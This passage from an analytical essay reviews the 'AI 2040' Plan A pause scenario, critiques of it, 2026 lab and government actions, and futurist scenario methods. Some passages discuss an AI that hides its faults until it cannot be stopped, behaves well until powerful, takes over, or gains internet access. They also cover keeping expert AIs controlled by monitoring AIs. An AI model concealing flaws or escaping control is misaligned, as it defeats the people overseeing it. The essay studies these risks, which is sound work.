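| 2029 | The United States and China agree, and companies stop training new models but keep running existing ones |
| 2030 | Most of the world's countries form a consortium to oversee AI |
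| Early 2030s | The two countries raise the ceiling step by step |
| About 2035 | They hold it at the level of top human experts, and AI and robots do most of the work |
| 2035–2039 | Huge numbers of AI copies work on alignment inside guarded data centers |
| 2040 | People give AIs they now trust the final say over nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows |

This scenario is slow only compared with *AI 2027*. Economic output is growing about 85 percent a year by 2033, and only 8 percent of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037. The government pays everyone a "citizen's dividend" out of the income from AI.

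The last part of the deal is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States builds its new data centers in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, where each can destroy the other's without starting a world war. The chips also stop working unless the rival keeps sending them encrypted messages. If either side cheats, the other can destroy the computing power added since the deal, which would put both back roughly where they started.

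The authors compare Plan A with four alternatives. In Plan B the United States sabotages foreign AI projects to gain time. In Plan C the leading American lab uses up its lead on safety work, much as in the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*. Plan D is an unrestrained race, and Plan S shuts down AI research.

### Why its authors also fear going too slowly

Larsen, Kokotajlo and their colleagues don't want the pause to last much longer than it has to, mainly because they expect the deal to break down eventually. Alexander points to arms control. The treaties that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted a few decades. Russia suspended the last one in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran little more than two years after it took effect.

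If the deal has a 3 percent chance of collapsing each year, it has a 72 percent chance of lasting the 11 years from 2029 to 2040, but only a 22 percent chance of lasting 50 years. If the yearly risk is 10 percent, the deal will probably collapse within the 11 years.

Cheating also becomes more dangerous with time. The authors assume that China hides the missing 1.5 percent of its chips and uses them to train a military AI. They calculate that the project would take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so the deal has to achieve its purpose before then. Chips and algorithms keep improving, and once a university's computers could train a dangerous AI, inspectors could not find every place where someone might be doing so. Alexander adds that delay leaves people exposed to other dangers that AI might reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

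This is why Plan A lets AI advance only to the level of top human experts. The authors think people could control such systems inside secure data centers, with other AIs watching them, even if the systems were imperfectly aligned. The authors don't think this would work for a superintelligence. The expert-level AIs would do the alignment research that people alone might not finish in ten years.

### Would both governments sign?

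Dave Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the American and Chinese governments could share a fear of uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who should be ahead. Plan A gives China access to American algorithms and time to catch up. Beijing therefore has good reason to sign, and Washington has good reason to refuse. If the deal preserved the American lead, Beijing would see it as containment.

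China may also feel no need for a deal. The critical essay *Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and says China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. Kokotajlo replied below the essay that whoever is falling behind has more reason to want a deal, so if China caught up, the United States would become more interested. But by that reasoning only one country would be willing at a time, and a deal needs both. Both might be willing at once if neither could tell who would win, or if both feared losing control of AI more than they feared each other.

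The usual answer to doubts about political will is that a crisis would change what is possible. The British foreign policy institute Chatham House concludes in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) that rapid progress toward global rules may be feasible only after a crisis. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the security consultancy Gladstone AI, expect an "AI Chernobyl", a deadly accident that frightens Trump and Xi into negotiating directly. Jeremie Harris told Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that a formal treaty is a non-starter because the US Senate would have to ratify it.

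In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a collection of objections and replies, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares the situation to January 2020, when lockdowns and trillions of dollars in cash payments would have sounded absurd. The comparison is a good answer to people who say the plan is politically impossible. It also means that a deliberative scenario might have to begin with a dramatic one, in which two frightened leaders settle the terms in a few days. The crisis would also have to come in time, and it might not if Kokotajlo's main worry came true and an AI hid its faults until nobody could stop it.

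Kokotajlo has since changed his mind and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies before inviting China to do the same. Because Chinese labs build largely on American progress, he expects them to slow down if American labs do.

### Could they check, and at what price?

The checking looks feasible in principle, but the equipment for it doesn't exist yet. About 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI is in data centers too large to hide, according to 80,000 Hours, and the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion. Alexander thinks it would take one or two years to develop. Jeremie Harris said that if the American president demanded a Chinese slowdown today, nobody could confirm that it was happening. If a crisis came before the equipment was ready, both sides would have to rely on trust.

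Other critics worry that the monitoring would work too well. In the scenario, nearly everything people do involves AI, and new open-weight models above a certain level are banned, so people would have to run advanced AI on monitored machines. *Is it Actually a Deal?* lists a worldwide limit equivalent to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for data center services that keep no record of what users type. The limit for services without that protection is 100 billion, a million times as many. The energy writer Ramez Naam, whom Mowshowitz quotes, calls the proposals well-intentioned but profoundly authoritarian.

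Kokotajlo answered that surveillance would be worse under plans B, C and D, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about how they trained it. He added that Plan A would still work with far more private use and without the ban on open models. His comparison with a race is fair, but once every data center has the equipment for reading its traffic, a government could keep the equipment and drop the privacy rules. Nothing in the deal would make its rival object. Kokotajlo accepted that this could happen and said it could also happen under every other plan on offer.

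### Would limits on chips miss better algorithms?

Plan A controls hardware, but a good enough algorithm might not need much of it. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought researchers would probably discover and publish a method that makes AI superhuman on modest machines, and that the plan's openness would spread the method worldwide. The commenter wanted governments to restrict what AI researchers may publish, as they do with knowledge of nuclear weapons.

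The project replied that Plan A does hold algorithms back. Researchers may look for new methods but have to publish them, and the consortium decides which ones are too dangerous to use. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to judge whether a company's AI was safe. Another participant asked what would happen if only Washington and Beijing had a very efficient algorithm. Each could run it secretly and would have to trust the other not to. The original commenter conceded that this would still be very bad news and that restricting publication would mainly buy time.

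How serious the problem is depends on how much computing power it takes to discover new algorithms. One participant estimated that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large computers, which would make a breakthrough in a small laboratory unlikely. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic considers compute important to AI research, which partly supports this estimate. But an algorithm that takes a huge data center to discover may need little compute to run, and Plan A would already have published it.

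### Would the deal last?

The strongest objection to Plan A comes from Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the software-explosion estimates. Plan A holds back software while the number of chips grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Davidson calls this growing stock "dry tinder" because, if the deal broke down, the resulting intelligence explosion would have far more computing power behind it.

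The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A hundredfold increase would therefore make it about 25 times as fast, and a ten-thousandfold increase about 625 times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about 14 hours if it collapsed in 2040.

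The threat to destroy each other's data centers is supposed to prevent this, but Davidson doubts that either country would carry it out. Suppose the United States cheats. China can destroy the American data centers and lose its own, or it can keep its own and join the race. Fear of retaliation, which stops nuclear powers from attacking each other, would here stop a country from punishing a cheat. By the 2030s, punishing a cheat would also require destroying chip factories and robots, which would make up most of the physical economy.

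The two sides might not agree on whether anyone had cheated. Radar can detect a missile launch, but *Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the evidence of a forbidden AI project would be the opinion of experts, who often disagree. Davidson suggests programming reliable AI systems to destroy the data centers of any country that breaks the deal, without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat believable by taking a hugely consequential decision away from people.

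*Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review, responds that speed may not be the main source of danger. If alignment research has advanced by the time the deal collapses, a fast explosion in 2035 could be safer than a slower one in 2030. Davidson's argument is compatible with this. He thinks the extra speed matters little to someone who already considers disaster nearly certain, but a great deal to someone who puts the risk at 10 percent because they expect a shortage of compute to prevent an explosion.

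Davidson would do the reverse of Plan A at first, banning new chips and data centers while developers slowly improve the software. If that turned out to be unsafe, governments could build more data centers later, whereas nobody would willingly demolish data centers worth trillions. The drawbacks are that better software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do and may produce models that reason in a form people can't read.

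The deal also has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way to make AI learn on the job. American regulators think it is too dangerous, but Chinese regulators disagree. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that also binds the United States. *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that countries sign agreements to get something better than this, such as the World Trade Organization's process for resolving trade disputes. Kokotajlo replied that his team would welcome a better procedure and that even this arrangement improves on the present. He is probably right that it is an improvement, but Plan A is still only half deliberative, because everyone could see the evidence and argue about it but two people would decide.

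### A longer halt, or none

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works, called the scenario the best concrete vision of a good future he had seen, but he doubts it would work as written. He expects people who study alignment with AI's help to settle on wrong answers and press ahead. He prefers Plan S and thinks Plan A's main value is the alarming evidence it might produce, which could persuade leaders to stop altogether.

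Larsen and colleagues think Plan S might even be better, but they recommend against it because they expect such an agreement to be unstable and hard to sell. *Plan A by AI 2040* adds that a total halt would slow some of the most promising safety research and give voters less reason to support the halt, since there would be no growth to pay for a citizen's dividend. The review also doubts that a taboo on AI research would be enough to slow it tenfold, as it does in the scenario's Plan S. Governments would need intrusive surveillance because the line between forbidden and ordinary computer science is hard to draw.

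Other critics see no need for any of this. The economist Maxwell Tabarrok asks what researchers could have learned by pausing in 2023 that would have made the models of 2026 safe. He argues that alignment has improved alongside capability because customers want products that follow instructions. This is a reasonable account of faults that customers notice, but it doesn't cover an AI that behaves well until it has the power to do otherwise, because customers would have nothing to complain about beforehand.

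Many of these disagreements depend on how capable AI will become. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, observed that Plan A's critics mostly assume superintelligence isn't close, while its supporters think it is nearly certain by 2040. Unsure which group was right, he suggested that they agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25 percent or a devastating engineered pandemic, and consider a slowdown only if enough of them appeared. Skeptics could accept this because they expect the signs never to appear. Mowshowitz liked the idea but doubted that anyone would keep to such an agreement, since developers have often passed agreed warning signs without stopping.

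### The long reflection and the price of waiting

Some philosophers have imagined a much longer wait than Plan A's. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposed that humanity first make itself safe from extinction, then begin a "long reflection" on what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible. Past societies were confident about moral views that nearly everyone now rejects, such as the defense of slavery, and people today are probably making mistakes too. A superintelligence could make such mistakes permanent. William MacAskill developed the same idea, but in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) he called it unlikely to happen in full and treated it as an ideal to approach.

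Robin Hanson attacked the proposal in *'Long Reflection' Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021). He argued that people constantly change the world irreversibly through millions of separate choices, so only something like a world government could prevent such changes for long enough. Hanson doubted that such a government would ever give up its power, and thought people learn more from trying different ways of life than from debating them. Plan A partly avoids this objection because it lets the economy change quickly and restrains only AI and the industry built on it. But its consortium would also have to decide when to end the wait. Plan A warns that the deal could collapse, but if Hanson is right about governments, there would also be a risk that it never ends.

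Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) raises a different objection. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die without a radical advance in medicine. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient with a fatal disease. A typical person today has perhaps 40 years left, but people who stayed as healthy as they are at 20 would live about 1,400 years on average. For someone who wants to live as long as possible, the gamble would be worth taking unless the chance of disaster exceeded 97 percent (1 − 40/1,400).

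That calculation compares having superintelligence now with never having it, but the harder question is whether to wait. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, so about 7 percent of those alive today would die during a ten-year delay. The table makes the simplifying assumption that a safe superintelligence would save everyone still living.

| Chance of disaster if built now | Chance of disaster after ten years | People saved if built now | People saved after ten years |
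|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 50% | 79% |
| 20% | 15% | 80% | 79% |
| 10% | 5% | 90% | 88% |

Kokotajlo estimates that Plan A would leave a final risk of 15 percent. At that level, waiting is worthwhile if the risk of going ahead now is above about 21 percent. Kokotajlo puts the present risk far higher, so his own estimates favor the plan. The case for waiting would be stronger if the expert-level AIs of the 2030s cured diseases in the meantime, as the scenario predicts.

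The answer changes again if future generations count. Bostrom calculated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, because so many people could live later. The 2026 paper deliberately considers only people who already exist, yet for many assumptions about risk it still favors moving quickly to very advanced AI and then pausing briefly before putting it fully to use. Bostrom warns, however, that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Plan A is similar but has a much longer pause.

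### What governments and labs had done by December 2026

Among governments and labs, only OpenAI stopped any frontier work in 2026, and only for days. In August, according to Axios, it announced a two-week pause of some training. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company reported that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These pauses show that a lab can stop when it wants to, but OpenAI chose when to start and end them, and its rivals didn't have to stop too.

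The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, has more participants but commits them to less. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Those are real changes, and the auditors could later help verify a slowdown. But the Accord is voluntary, and those two commitments don't limit how capable models may be or how fast companies may train them.

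On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. This resembles Plan A's rising ceiling, except that the agreement would be between companies rather than governments, and there would be no inspectors.

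OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure for a ceiling. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text, and lower values are better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196* that OpenAI published its own record and called on other labs to do the same.

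Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's figures four days later and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought using it would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its attempts at tasks. That method could make a model much better at research or hacking with little change in its perplexity. Kaplan's objections are also a problem for Plan A, because two rival governments would need a measure that neither could game.

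Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called the same day as Altman and Brockman for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. The announcement doesn't require other countries to do anything yet. Business Quarter reported that Burnham wants international principles to come before a dedicated British AI law, so it doesn't bind British companies either.

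Pressure for a slower pace also comes from inside the field. Employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking governments to "pace" frontier development. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues replied that they weren't sure the benefits would outweigh the harm of clumsy regulation. They proposed preparing anyway, for example by developing the technology to verify an agreement. This would be useful under Plan A, and little would be lost if nobody ever needed it. In November, Paul Christiano went further than the letter and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Christiano thought AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months, before any step in Plan A's timeline.

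In an AP-NORC poll published on October 8, 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. Our World in Data cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Politicians don't have to follow polls, and a person who wants slower AI may still oppose giving China access to American research. But Plan A predicts that AI will be the main issue in the 2028 presidential election, and a candidate who promised to slow it down would start with most voters already agreeing that it is moving too fast.

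## How do futurists build a scenario?

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* as a prediction and *AI 2040* as a recommendation, and these need different methods. Futurists, who study possible futures professionally, have developed such methods since the 1950s. Whatever the technology, some methods tend to produce scenarios of gradual change and others scenarios of sudden change, so it helps to know which method produced a scenario before drawing strong conclusions from its pace.

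### The main methods

Herman Kahn introduced scenarios at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US Air Force. He wanted officials to think through a nuclear war in detail. He started from a crisis, worked out what each government could do next, chose one response, and continued until the crisis ended in war or a settlement. Bishop and colleagues call Kahn's approach "genius forecasting" because it relies on one well-informed person's judgment. Its weakness is that outsiders can't see how that person got from one step to the next.

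In the early 1970s Pierre Wack's team at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell turned scenarios into a planning method. Wack first separated what was already bound to happen from what was still open. After heavy rain in the Himalayan foothills, for example, high water will reach the cities down the Ganges within days. His team wrote a few stories that shared the certain part and differed in the open part, and managers tested their plans against each one. In the oil market, the team saw that several exporting countries earned more than they could usefully spend, so those countries had little reason to increase production. Shell's managers had therefore already discussed a sudden price rise when one came in 1973.

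The two-by-two grid grew out of Shell's work. Peter Schwartz, who had run scenario planning there, popularized it in *The Art of the Long View* (1991). A group lists the forces that could affect its question, ranks them by importance and uncertainty, and draws the top two as crossing axes. It then writes a story for each of the four corners and considers how its decisions would turn out in each. Two axes rarely capture everything that matters. A related method, morphological analysis, allows more uncertainties, but five with three possible states each produce 243 combinations.

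The Delphi method also came from RAND, where Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer wanted a joint estimate from experts without the influence of rank and persuasion in a meeting. In an early experiment, they asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The experts answered separately, then saw anonymous reasons and data and answered again, for five rounds in all. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, but by the end the highest was about twice the lowest.

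Unlike most methods, backcasting starts from the future. Futurists describe a desirable or disastrous end state and ask what would have to happen just before it, and before that, until they reach the present. John Anderson used it at NASA because engineers who worked forward from existing technology kept recommending small improvements. He asked them to suppose that a spacecraft had flown to Jupiter in one day. They listed the technologies such a flight would need, then the technologies those would need, until they reached research they could start soon.

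In role-play exercises, people act out the decisions themselves. The American military ran war games of this kind in the 1950s to simulate the negotiations before a nuclear attack. In Intelligence Rising, players represent the United States, China and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu as they compete to develop transformative AI. The game began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and became more structured in 2019. Avin explains in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (2024) that it grew out of a survey of methods in which well-made role-plays were identified as especially promising.

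### Why some methods produce sudden stories

Working forward from present trends usually produces a gradual story, because a continued curve has no breaks. Bishop and colleagues think that clients find this approach easier, but that it probably gives more conventional results. Delphi panels also tend to favor gradual change. An expert who expects a sudden break has to persuade the others in writing or move toward their answers, and the final estimate usually falls near the middle. *Global Discontinuity* (2023) finds a similar bias in mainstream studies of the world's future. It attributes the bias partly to gradualist theories of change, a preference for things researchers can quantify, and close ties to policymaking.

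Role-play tends toward sudden stories. A few players each control a whole government or company, the game lasts an afternoon, and something has to happen in every round. Nobody plays the businesses that keep old equipment until it wears out. The exercise described in the AI Futures Project's *About Us* takes four hours and 8 to 14 players. It starts in April 2027 of the group's scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. Most games end with superintelligence, and all include cyberattacks. These results show what people might do in an emergency, but not how likely one is, because the game begins with one.

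Novelists and screenwriters are drawn to extremes for a different reason. Avin points out that they have to entertain people, and that they prefer AI with a body to the software people are more likely to encounter.

Backcasting can produce either dramatic or deliberative scenarios. Anderson's flight to Jupiter required breakthroughs, while *AI 2040*, which also describes a path its authors want, describes ten years of negotiation and monitoring. In a two-by-two grid, the choice of axes determines how many of the scenarios are dramatic. If one axis is pace, two of the four worlds will be fast even if the group thinks fast change is very unlikely.

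Some scenario researchers use the term "hidden discontinuity" for a large change that comes from slow processes, or from several trends that each look unremarkable. Gradual disempowerment would be an example, and a group that looks only for dramatic events when building scenarios would miss it.

### The grid applied to AI

Let one axis be the pace of AI development and the other the number of actors whose decisions settle the outcome.

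If change is slow and many actors shape it, AI improves over decades while firms, hospitals, regulators and households work out how to use it. Electrification is the closest precedent. Mistakes usually stay local long enough for others to learn from them, but because nobody is in charge of the overall process, people may come to depend on AI without choosing to.

If change is slow and few actors decide, a handful of companies or governments control the best models and the chips that run them. *AI 2040* fits this case because two presidents settle its hardest questions. People have time to notice an error, but the public can correct it only if those few agree.

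A fast world with many deciding actors would come about if new methods leaked within weeks, so that AI research sped up in many places at once. No one would gain a decisive strategic advantage, but each laboratory would have a reason to skip tests, and any one of them could release something dangerous before governments agreed on a rule.

In the remaining world, one project pulls far ahead, and its leaders, its government or the AI itself decides for everyone. *AI 2027* is the fullest example. A good outcome depends on the judgment of very few people, who have only weeks to decide.

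The grid leaves out whether people debate the path beforehand, so it doesn't separate deliberation from drift. Adding that question as a third axis would give eight scenarios, which is more than most groups want to write.

### Nanotechnology as an earlier test

In the early 2000s, people disagreed about nanotechnology in much the way they now disagree about AI. Some thought it was a new name for chemistry and materials science. Others expected an "assembler", a programmable machine that could build almost anything from molecules, including copies of itself. In *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, the economist Robin Hanson started from a modest assumption and added a stronger one at each step, without taking a side.

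| Scenario | What it adds | Some consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic precision | Manufacturers can place some atoms where they want | Cheaper, smaller computers and sensors, perhaps tiny medical implants |
| General plants | Flexible factories replace most specialized ones | More varied products that change faster |
| Local production | Small automated plants in or near homes do most manufacturing | Hobbyists design products, and people share stolen designs |
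| Over-capacity | Local plants are so cheap that they mostly sit idle | Most of a product's cost is design, marketing and regulation, as with software |
| Self-reproduction | A plant can copy itself in much less than a year | The first to achieve it may gain a sudden commercial or military advantage |

Only the last step makes the story dramatic. Hanson thought the milder scenarios were more likely, but that the radical ones were worth studying because they were more consequential. The size of the advantage would depend on how cheap ordinary manufacturing had already become. How suddenly it arrived would depend on the copying time, the leader's head start and whether anyone had designs ready for the new machines. A plant that copies itself every three months becomes 16 plants in a year, while one that copies itself every day becomes more than a billion in 30 days if materials don't run out.

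The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Nanotechnology Tomorrows* assumes a tabletop factory that can build a copy of itself in less than a day. A dozen experts had joined the project by January 2007, according to IEET's *Treder's CRN Develops Nanotech Development Scenarios* (2007), and more than 50 people from six continents eventually took part. They worked for several months through conference calls, online chat and shared documents. Their only guideline was that the technology should arrive no later than 2022.

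The eight stories they wrote differ mainly in the world around the machine. In one, summarized by Nanowerk, hobbyists improve a clumsy 3D printer that makes most of its own parts, and large retailers begin to worry. Another starts with Singapore and Malaysia quarreling over the price of water. In a third, which the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology tells as a journalist's notes, China collapses into anarchy in 2014, a global recession follows, and the world learns only afterward of a secret Chinese program to build desktop factories. The hobbyists' story is close to the slow world with many actors, and the Chinese story is close to the fast world with few.

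Hanson therefore varied the technology and said little about politics, while the Center fixed the technology and varied the politics. Hanson's approach is better for finding out which assumption makes a future dramatic, and the Center's is better for testing a policy, since a response that works in one story may be dangerous in another. But the Center's deadline excluded any world in which the machines came later or never, including the real one. When the stories came out, Foresight Institute's *Eight nanotechnology scenarios sketch possibilities* advised readers who found the dates too early to substitute their own. The ideas still work with later dates, but governments would have more time to prepare, which could change the plot.

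### How the AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo's scenario writing began at an AI Impacts workshop where participants wrote short stories about the future of AI. In an interview with jasmi.news, *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, he recalled that some people described a day in an invented character's life, while he and others wrote dated timelines. He spent about two months, half-time, expanding his timeline into *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021). *AI 2027* took five people more than half a year of full-time work.

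The AI 2027 team wrote their scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and did it again. About 25 tabletop exercises informed the scenario, and more than 100 people commented on a draft in December 2024. Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

When the team reached the strangest parts of 2027, it paused to play war games and took ideas from them. In one game, players asked their superhuman AIs to build reliable lie detectors. Two rival governments could then question each other's leaders every day about whether anyone was breaking a treaty, which made the treaty credible. The president also used the detectors to test officials' loyalty, and the results led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo said the team had not thought of any of this before, which is a good argument for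 using role-play to generate ideas.

The writers found the first ending, in which AI kills almost everyone, most plausible. For the second, they used a form of backcasting, looking for the most likely way that people could stay in control from the same starting point. They don't endorse every choice in that ending. Including both endings doesn't mean they considered them equally likely.

Some details also have stronger evidence than others. Extrapolated trends in computing power and benchmark scores support much of the story through 2026. For politics, the writers asked people in Washington and then made their best guess. In an early draft, California passed an AI safety bill that never became law in reality.

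### How the Centre for Future Generations built its scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) built its scenarios for policymakers between August 2024 and April 2025, using pace and concentration as the two axes. It began with morphological analysis. The team listed 25 factors that could change major decisions, such as where governments and companies invest billions, and kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. One was whether AI could make AI research at least three times faster, and another was whether one developer was at least a year ahead.

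Two defining features of dramatic scenarios are not among the final nine. CFG treated a jump to superintelligence within a month mainly as something that makes misalignment more likely, and a decisive strategic advantage as a likely result of superintelligence.

Nine yes-or-no factors give 512 combinations. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, often by ruling out a pair of answers, which removes a quarter of the total. For example, it ruled out an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, reasoning that AI would then probably not become a national security priority. That exclusion is doubtful, since governments have raced to build many weapons that could not improve themselves. The team also dropped worlds with powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse, which it thought plausible but less useful for policy.

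CFG grouped the remaining combinations into ten storylines and drafted them year by year. It then collected comments from 20 experts in several rounds, an approach borrowed from the Delphi method. The team had assumed an arms race would lead to open conflict, but some experts expected a long standoff between cautious powers, so the finished scenario includes both endings.

CFG's *The future of AI* presents five scenarios, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff, each with two endings. Even the most gradual one has a dramatic turning point. In Plateau, progress is stalling when a leading company tries one last enormous training run in 2027. If the run disappoints, investors pull out and AI becomes an ordinary tool. If it succeeds, a rival releases a comparable open-weight model, hackers remove its safeguards, and a wave of automated cyberattacks follows. Writing two endings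 encourages such turning points, because the story needs an event where the endings diverge.

### Should a scenario carry a probability?

CFG decided against giving its scenarios probabilities because it wanted policymakers to think about the choices that lead to each future, not about which future was most likely. Many planners in Shell's tradition agree. Bishop and colleagues report that futurists stopped offering a best case, a worst case and a middle case because clients almost always chose the middle one. Probabilities could similarly lead readers to settle on the most likely scenario.

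Wright, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Improving scenario methodology*, describe a more theoretical defense of planning by plausibility, made by the scenario researcher James Derbyshire. It draws on the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who proposed judging a possible event by how surprised one would be if it happened. Several rival futures can all be unsurprising, but their probabilities can't add up to more than 100 percent, so giving probability to a new one means taking it from the others. Derbyshire argues that planning by plausibility is the best way to decide for anyone who accepts Shackle's assumptions. Shackle also thought accurate forecasting was impossible, because people act on their predictions and so change what happens.

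Other futurists have tried to calculate the probabilities. In cross-impact analysis, experts estimate how likely each event is, then how much each event would change the chances of every other. A computer runs the combinations many times and counts how often each event occurs. With 20 events, the experts must judge 380 influences (20 × 19), which Bishop and colleagues consider almost impossible to do validly.

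Leaving out numerical probabilities doesn't remove the need to judge how likely a scenario is. CFG had to decide which combinations were implausible enough to discard, and an official with a limited budget must decide which futures deserve money. A rough estimate is often enough for these decisions. If a $1 billion precaution would prevent $100 billion of damage in one scenario, it pays for itself when that scenario has more than a 1 percent chance of happening, so the official only has to judge whether the chance is above or below 1 percent.

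Kokotajlo says the chance of events unfolding exactly as in *AI 2027* is "extremely small", since every added detail lowers it, but he expects broad similarities. He would like many people to write scenarios, so that readers see a branching set of possible futures instead of a single path. A contest for alternatives drew only about 15 entries, most of them poor.

*Scenario Forecasting Workshop* describes a way to connect stories to forecasts without rating the stories themselves. Participants each wrote a five-stage path from the present to superintelligence and discussed it in groups of three. They asked one another when they would expect superintelligence if they had seen a scenario come true up to a given stage. Someone who expects it in 2040 might answer 2030 after the second stage, which would make that stage's events worth watching for.

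## Do vivid stories distort our sense of what is likely?

Readers of a scenario form an opinion about how likely it is, even if its writers deliberately gave no probability. Details can easily mislead them, because a detail often makes a story more convincing while making it less probable, since it is one more thing that has to come true.

### Linda, Poland and the conjunction fallacy

Two things can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people follow this rule of probability. They described Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. Then they asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the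 second option, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman used the term "conjunction fallacy" for the mistake of judging a detailed story more probable than one of its parts.

Expertise did little to prevent this error. When 103 internists ranked a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood, an average of 91 percent of their rankings placed the combination of a typical symptom and a very unusual one above the unusual one alone.

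Some psychologists object that the students were only following the conventions of conversation. Someone who sees "bank teller" beside "feminist bank teller" may assume that the plain version means a teller who isn't a feminist. To rule out that reading, Tversky and Kahneman changed the plain version to a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57 percent still rated the feminist teller as more likely. When they asked people which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56 percent chose the feminist teller. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did better, but 36 percent still got it wrong.

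The most relevant experiment for scenario writers took place in July 1982 at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high as the first's, at 0.47 percent compared with 0.14 percent.

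No forecaster saw both questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which was wrong. Mentioning the invasion may have made a break in relations seem too likely, or the group not told about Poland may have overlooked the most plausible cause and guessed too low. Tversky and Kahneman allow for both kinds of error. A scenario can therefore correct a reader's estimate as well as distort it.

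Motives have a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman under police investigation and asked students to rank what the police might conclude. 23 percent thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. When the statement added that he did it to keep the employee from talking to the police, 50 percent did. But a killing for that particular motive can't be more likely than a killing for any reason. Scenarios about AI are full of such motives, because a story has to explain why a company cut corners or why a government stole a model.

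### What scenario exercises did to experts

Consultants often recommend scenarios as a cure for overconfidence. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this by asking political experts to imagine different futures for Canada, which then faced a possible breakup, and for the Japanese economy. Econlib (2006) reports that the experts' probabilities added up to about 100 percent before the exercise, as they should, but that the average expert's total for Canada was 158 percent afterward.

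The experts had split a vague possibility into specific ones, such as that Quebec might secede and Alberta might then consider joining the United States. Each path seemed plausible while an expert was thinking about it, and it was hard to keep all the others in mind at once.

According to LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, the effect was stronger in specialists than in people from outside the field, and stronger for stories about change than for stories in which things stayed the same. It was also stronger in the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and criticize their own views, than in hedgehogs, who explain most things by one big theory. Foxes were nonetheless the better forecasters in the rest of the study. When Tetlock pointed out the inconsistency, hedgehogs tended to return to their original estimates, while foxes moved toward those formed during the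 exercise.

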